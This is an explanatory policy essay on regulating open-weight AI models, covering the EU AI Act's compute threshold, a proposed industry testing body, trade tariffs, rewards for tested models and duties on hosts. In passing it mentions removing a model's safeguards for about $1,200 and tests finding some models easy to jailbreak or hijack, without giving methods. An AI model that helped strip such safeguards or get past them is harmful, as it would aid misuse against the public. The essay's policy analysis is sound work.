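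An extension would bring in American open-weight developers and give defenders slightly more time. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out on 1 December, and a full 30-day delay would have made that 205 days. The review would not affect Chinese labs, because it relies on companies that want the American government's goodwill. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the policy consultant Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). About two weeks after the White House official described Mythos as a threshold, Z.ai, which had no reason to ask Washington first, published GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos on one hacking test.

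### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act applies even to companies that haven't made voluntary commitments. It covers any general-purpose model offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based and whether or not it charges for the model. The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that the code covers both open and closed models. Because open-weight developers can hardly monitor downloaded copies, the code encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the businesses that build on their models.

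Signing the code simplifies a company's dealings with the European Commission. The Commission mainly checks whether a signatory keeps to the code, and may count compliance in the company's favour when setting a fine. A company that refuses to sign can expect more requests for information about how it meets the Act.

Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required. That same month, Özcan and colleagues pointed out that Meta had published the weights of its most advanced models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. Meta is still bound by the Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks and, as Axios notes, to report serious incidents to regulators.

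This legal fallback gives companies more reason to sign. A company that refuses still bears many of the same burdens, which it could avoid under a purely voluntary scheme, so signing adds little to them and simplifies its dealings with the regulator. The French company Mistral reportedly committed to the code early. No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories in August 2025, but a Chinese lab that offers a model in Europe has the same legal duties as Meta.

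The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Act gave the Commission the power to enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is €4.5 billion for a company with sales of €150 billion, and €15 million for a lab with sales of €200 million. A lab with no staff or property in Europe might not pay, but it would then risk its European business, which may matter more to it than the fine.

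The Act can also miss capable models. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk", and so has the strictest duties, if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is

operations = 6 × parameters in use × fragments of training text

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. Training a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token on 30 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. The European Commission can still apply the stricter duties to such a model, but it has to notice the model first. Distillation lets more developers stay below the threshold, because a follower can reach the same ability with less computing.

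People who modify models generally avoid the obligations placed on developers. The European Commission's guidelines treat a modifier as the developer of a new model only if the changes take more than about a third of the computing used for the original. Someone who spends $1,200 removing GLM-5.3's safeguards uses far less than that.

A developer can also formally withdraw from Europe through its licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withholds rights to its image-reading models from people and companies based in the EU, though they can easily find copies. Licences are generally weak barriers. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open models even though the licence prohibited it.

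### A testing body run by the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body that would test advanced models before release. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. CNN reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing how to create the body, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

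FINRA, an industry body, inspects brokers and punishes those who break its rules, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. An industry body can usually change its tests faster than Congress can change a law, which would be valuable in AI. But FINRA's power comes from a statute. Most brokers who deal with the public have to join it, and a broker that FINRA expels can no longer do that business. Without a similar law, membership in an AI body would be voluntary, and its harshest punishment would be expulsion. If a law did require membership, the body could cover every developer that sells in the United States, but not a developer abroad that only gives its weights away.

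Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find problems but can't on their own change companies' behaviour. Someone also has to set standards for measurement, tell the right people when a model fails, and require the company to fix it. Bogen warned that evaluations could otherwise become a "checkbox exercise", as the chemical industry's audits seem to have become.

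Elon Musk suggested including outsiders from the start by having the big American labs and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" test one another's models before release. Rivals would have the skill and the motive to find faults. But they would also see each other's unreleased work, and American labs are unlikely to give early access to companies they accuse of covert distillation.

### Tariffs and certified countries

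A government that can't punish a foreign developer may be able to pressure the developer's government. The economist William Nordhaus proposed this approach for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Countries in the club agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a small tariff on all imports from countries outside it. Nordhaus modelled 15 regions and found that, without tariffs, no club that made large emissions cuts was stable, because every country did better by free riding. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, tariffs of a few per cent brought in nearly all the regions, but at $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff wasn't enough.

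The condition for a country to join is roughly

tariff × exports to the club > yearly cost of meeting the club's standard

Suppose a country exports $400 billion of goods a year to a club that requires its members to make AI developers test their models. A 3% tariff would cost its exporters at most about $12 billion. The country should join if regulating its developers costs less than the tariff would. The same condition explains the result at $100 a ton, since a stricter standard raises the cost of regulating but not the cost of the tariff.

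A 3% tariff on the AI model itself would have no effect, because the model is free to download. The club would have to tax unrelated goods, so a toymaker in Guangdong would pay a tariff because a software company was careless. Nordhaus's plan does this deliberately, to give every exporter a reason to lobby for joining. But China could respond with its own tariffs, and Nordhaus accepted that international trade law would have to change to permit the penalty. A club would also have less leverage over China if its members already traded less with it.

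*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether their regulators enforce agreed standards. Member countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and might refuse to sell those countries the specialised chips that AI needs. A related paper, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, points to precedents such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well governments oversee their airlines rather than auditing the airlines itself.

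Certification suits open weights in one respect, because the developer's own government can act before publication, while the weights can still be controlled. The trade penalty is harder to apply. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used GLM-5.3 to design a washing machine, so importers would have to declare what AI their suppliers used, and many wouldn't know. The threat to restrict chip sales has also lost some of its force, because the United States already limits sales of the best chips to China. Washington could offer to relax those limits in return for certification, but Amodei and others want them tighter. Ho and colleagues list getting countries to take part among the main difficulties for any such organisation.

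### Rewards for open models that pass tests

Some proposals would make tested open models more attractive instead of punishing untested ones. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose a trade with the leading labs. The labs want protection from antitrust lawsuits (a "safe harbour") so that they can cooperate against security threats and model theft. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each one passed an independent risk evaluation.

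This would bind the leaders, who have mostly made safety promises already, and would affect outside developers through competition. Gupta and colleagues argue that many developers start with Chinese models because American open releases are too irregular to plan around. They cite tests in which Chinese models were much easier to jailbreak or hijack. A reliable supply of tested American models could attract businesses that now build on untested ones, but not criminals, who want a model that does as they ask. Each scheduled release would also give criminals another model to modify, so the plan depends heavily on how strict the evaluations are. It could also hurt small American open-weight companies, which would have to compete with free models from much richer labs.

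Hedlin (2026) proposes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the government publish performance and safety targets and promise a fixed sum to any American lab whose open-weight model meets them. It would pay only on delivery, as governments have done to encourage new vaccines. Hedlin thinks the fund would need tens of billions of dollars. Under the proposal, federal agencies would also favour secure American open models, and closed labs could sell the right to distil their models.

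A promised payment gives developers outside the commitments a reason to meet a safety target. A start-up might see a 40% chance of winning $2 billion and have to spend an extra $300 million to meet the target. Its expected winnings of $800 million would justify the expense, although a reputation for safety would not have. The scheme excludes Chinese labs, but Hedlin expects them to benefit from safer methods that American labs develop and share. He also argues that if the United States had strong open models of its own, a joint safety standard would restrain both countries, and Beijing would have less reason to see it as a trick to hold back Chinese companies.

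### Duties on companies that host or distribute models

Many users of a large open-weight model get it through a cloud company or a well-known website. These intermediaries are often American or European even when the developer is Chinese, so American and European governments can regulate them directly.

Axios reports that in 2025 the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The administration also considered issuing an advisory against using Chinese models and putting Chinese labs on the Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. According to Mozilla, by September 2026 Washington had debated and decided against a ban on open models. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, predicted that the administration would eventually prefer to create "large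 amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models, which would lead businesses to avoid them without a ban, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

Strict liability could amount to a ban too. Suppose a host makes $2 million a year in profit from one open model and believes it has a 1% chance each year of having to pay $500 million for a breach. Its expected loss is $5 million a year, so it drops the model, however carefully it monitors its customers. Honest customers who still want the model then run private copies, which nobody monitors, or rent from a host abroad. Amodei makes a similar objection to banning American businesses from using Chinese models. Such a ban would protect his company from competition, but legitimate businesses don't carry out the attacks.

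A duty that hosts can fulfil would work better. The law could require them to know their customers, watch for signs of attacks, keep records and close abusive accounts, and hold them liable only if they failed to do so. Large cloud companies already do much of this, so the extra cost would fall mainly on the small hosts that Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 exempts from review.

Websites that distribute weights could require a published safety test before listing a very capable model. This would give outside developers a reason to test, since a model missing from the main sites gets fewer users. The files could still circulate, because Alibaba runs a rival site in China and anyone can pass on a copy privately.

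### Who gains from the rules

A group of technology companies published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) on 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes Microsoft as the letter's shepherd. The letter started with 25 signatories and ended with more than 270, by Microsoft's count.

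The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They argued against prohibition because defenders need models as good as the attackers', closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and dependence on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to tie protections to demonstrated harms.

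Amodei agreed with them about competition and customers' control over their data, but not about defence. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defenders would need years, even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the rollout of COVID-19 vaccines.

The letter and mandatory testing conflict less than the publicity around them suggested. The signatories support rigorous evaluation, and Amodei opposes a ban. They disagree mainly about when a restriction is premature. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable if society can recover from the first case and the developer can then correct the model. Scam emails may meet both conditions, at least on hosted services. An open-weight model that helped start an epidemic would meet neither, so testing beforehand makes more sense than waiting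 for biology.

Both camps had money at stake. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open models would increase Nvidia's chip sales. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, notes that the leading closed developers would gain most from a crackdown. Axios reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business model. But a company's business model explains only part of its position, since OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's closest competitors, signed the letter within days. Of the six companies that would sign the White House Accord that September, only Anthropic did not sign the letter.

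The economic version of the accusation doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors more. Suppose every model needs a $10 million test. That is 0.05% of sales for a leader that sells $20 billion, and 25% for a start-up that sells $40 million. If the start-up gives up and half of its sales go to the leader, the leader gains $20 million in sales. At a profit of 60 cents on the dollar, it makes $12 million, more than it paid for the test.

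Supporters of testing reply that less capable models would be exempt, so the start-up would pay nothing. That is true for most small developers today, but it will be true for fewer of them if the threshold stays fixed. Ho and colleagues cited estimates in 2023 that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train now would cost $100 million in two years and $10 million in four, by which time the test would cost as much as the training. Lawmakers could raise the threshold to spare small developers, but the newly exempt models would be just as dangerous unless defences had improved. It would be better to keep the threshold and pay for small developers' tests with public money or a levy on the largest companies.

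The capture objection is most convincing where the rules are secret. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a left-right coalition wanted the White House to publish its review, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Nolan (2026) quotes Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, who wants a civilian agency to do this work where people can see and question it. The exemption for open models doesn't fully answer these critics. A developer that hasn't seen the text can't prepare for the exemption to end, and until then it can't get the approval that its closed rivals can show their customers.

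### When the weights are already public

The hardest case is a foreign developer that has already published a dangerous model. None of these instruments can recall the copies, but some could still affect how people use them or what the developer releases next.

| Instrument | Effect on the weights already published | Effect on the developer's next model |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing in American law | Could keep untested models off American services | Strong only if the developer wants American customers |
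| The voluntary American review | None | None unless the developer volunteers |
| The EU's AI Act | The Commission can order the model off the European market | Fines and lost business, if the developer cares about Europe |
| An industry testing body | None | Depends on a law or on customers who insist on its approval |
| Tariffs or certification of countries | None | Works through the developer's government |
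| Safe harbours and payments for tested models | Some lawful users may switch | More competition, but no duty to test |
| Duties on hosts and distributors | Monitoring of rented access, but not of private copies | Some reason to test, if the main sites require it |

Of these measures, duties on hosts are the most useful once a model has been released. They would probably stop or expose some amateurs, who can't afford data-centre chips and have to rent them, but would do little against a well-funded group with its own machines. The remaining protection against such a group is to fix software vulnerabilities and screen DNA orders before it can act.

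A developer's own government has the most power over its next model, because only that government can stop publication everywhere at once. If China added tests for biological and hacking ability to its existing security assessment and applied the assessment to published weights, that would do more to control Chinese open models than any American or European rule. American negotiators would probably have to accept the same tests for American open models in return. Beijing's interest in limiting foreign access to its best open models suggests it is willing in principle to control what its labs publish. But its motive may be to keep an advantage, in which case it could restrict foreign access to the weights without testing them.
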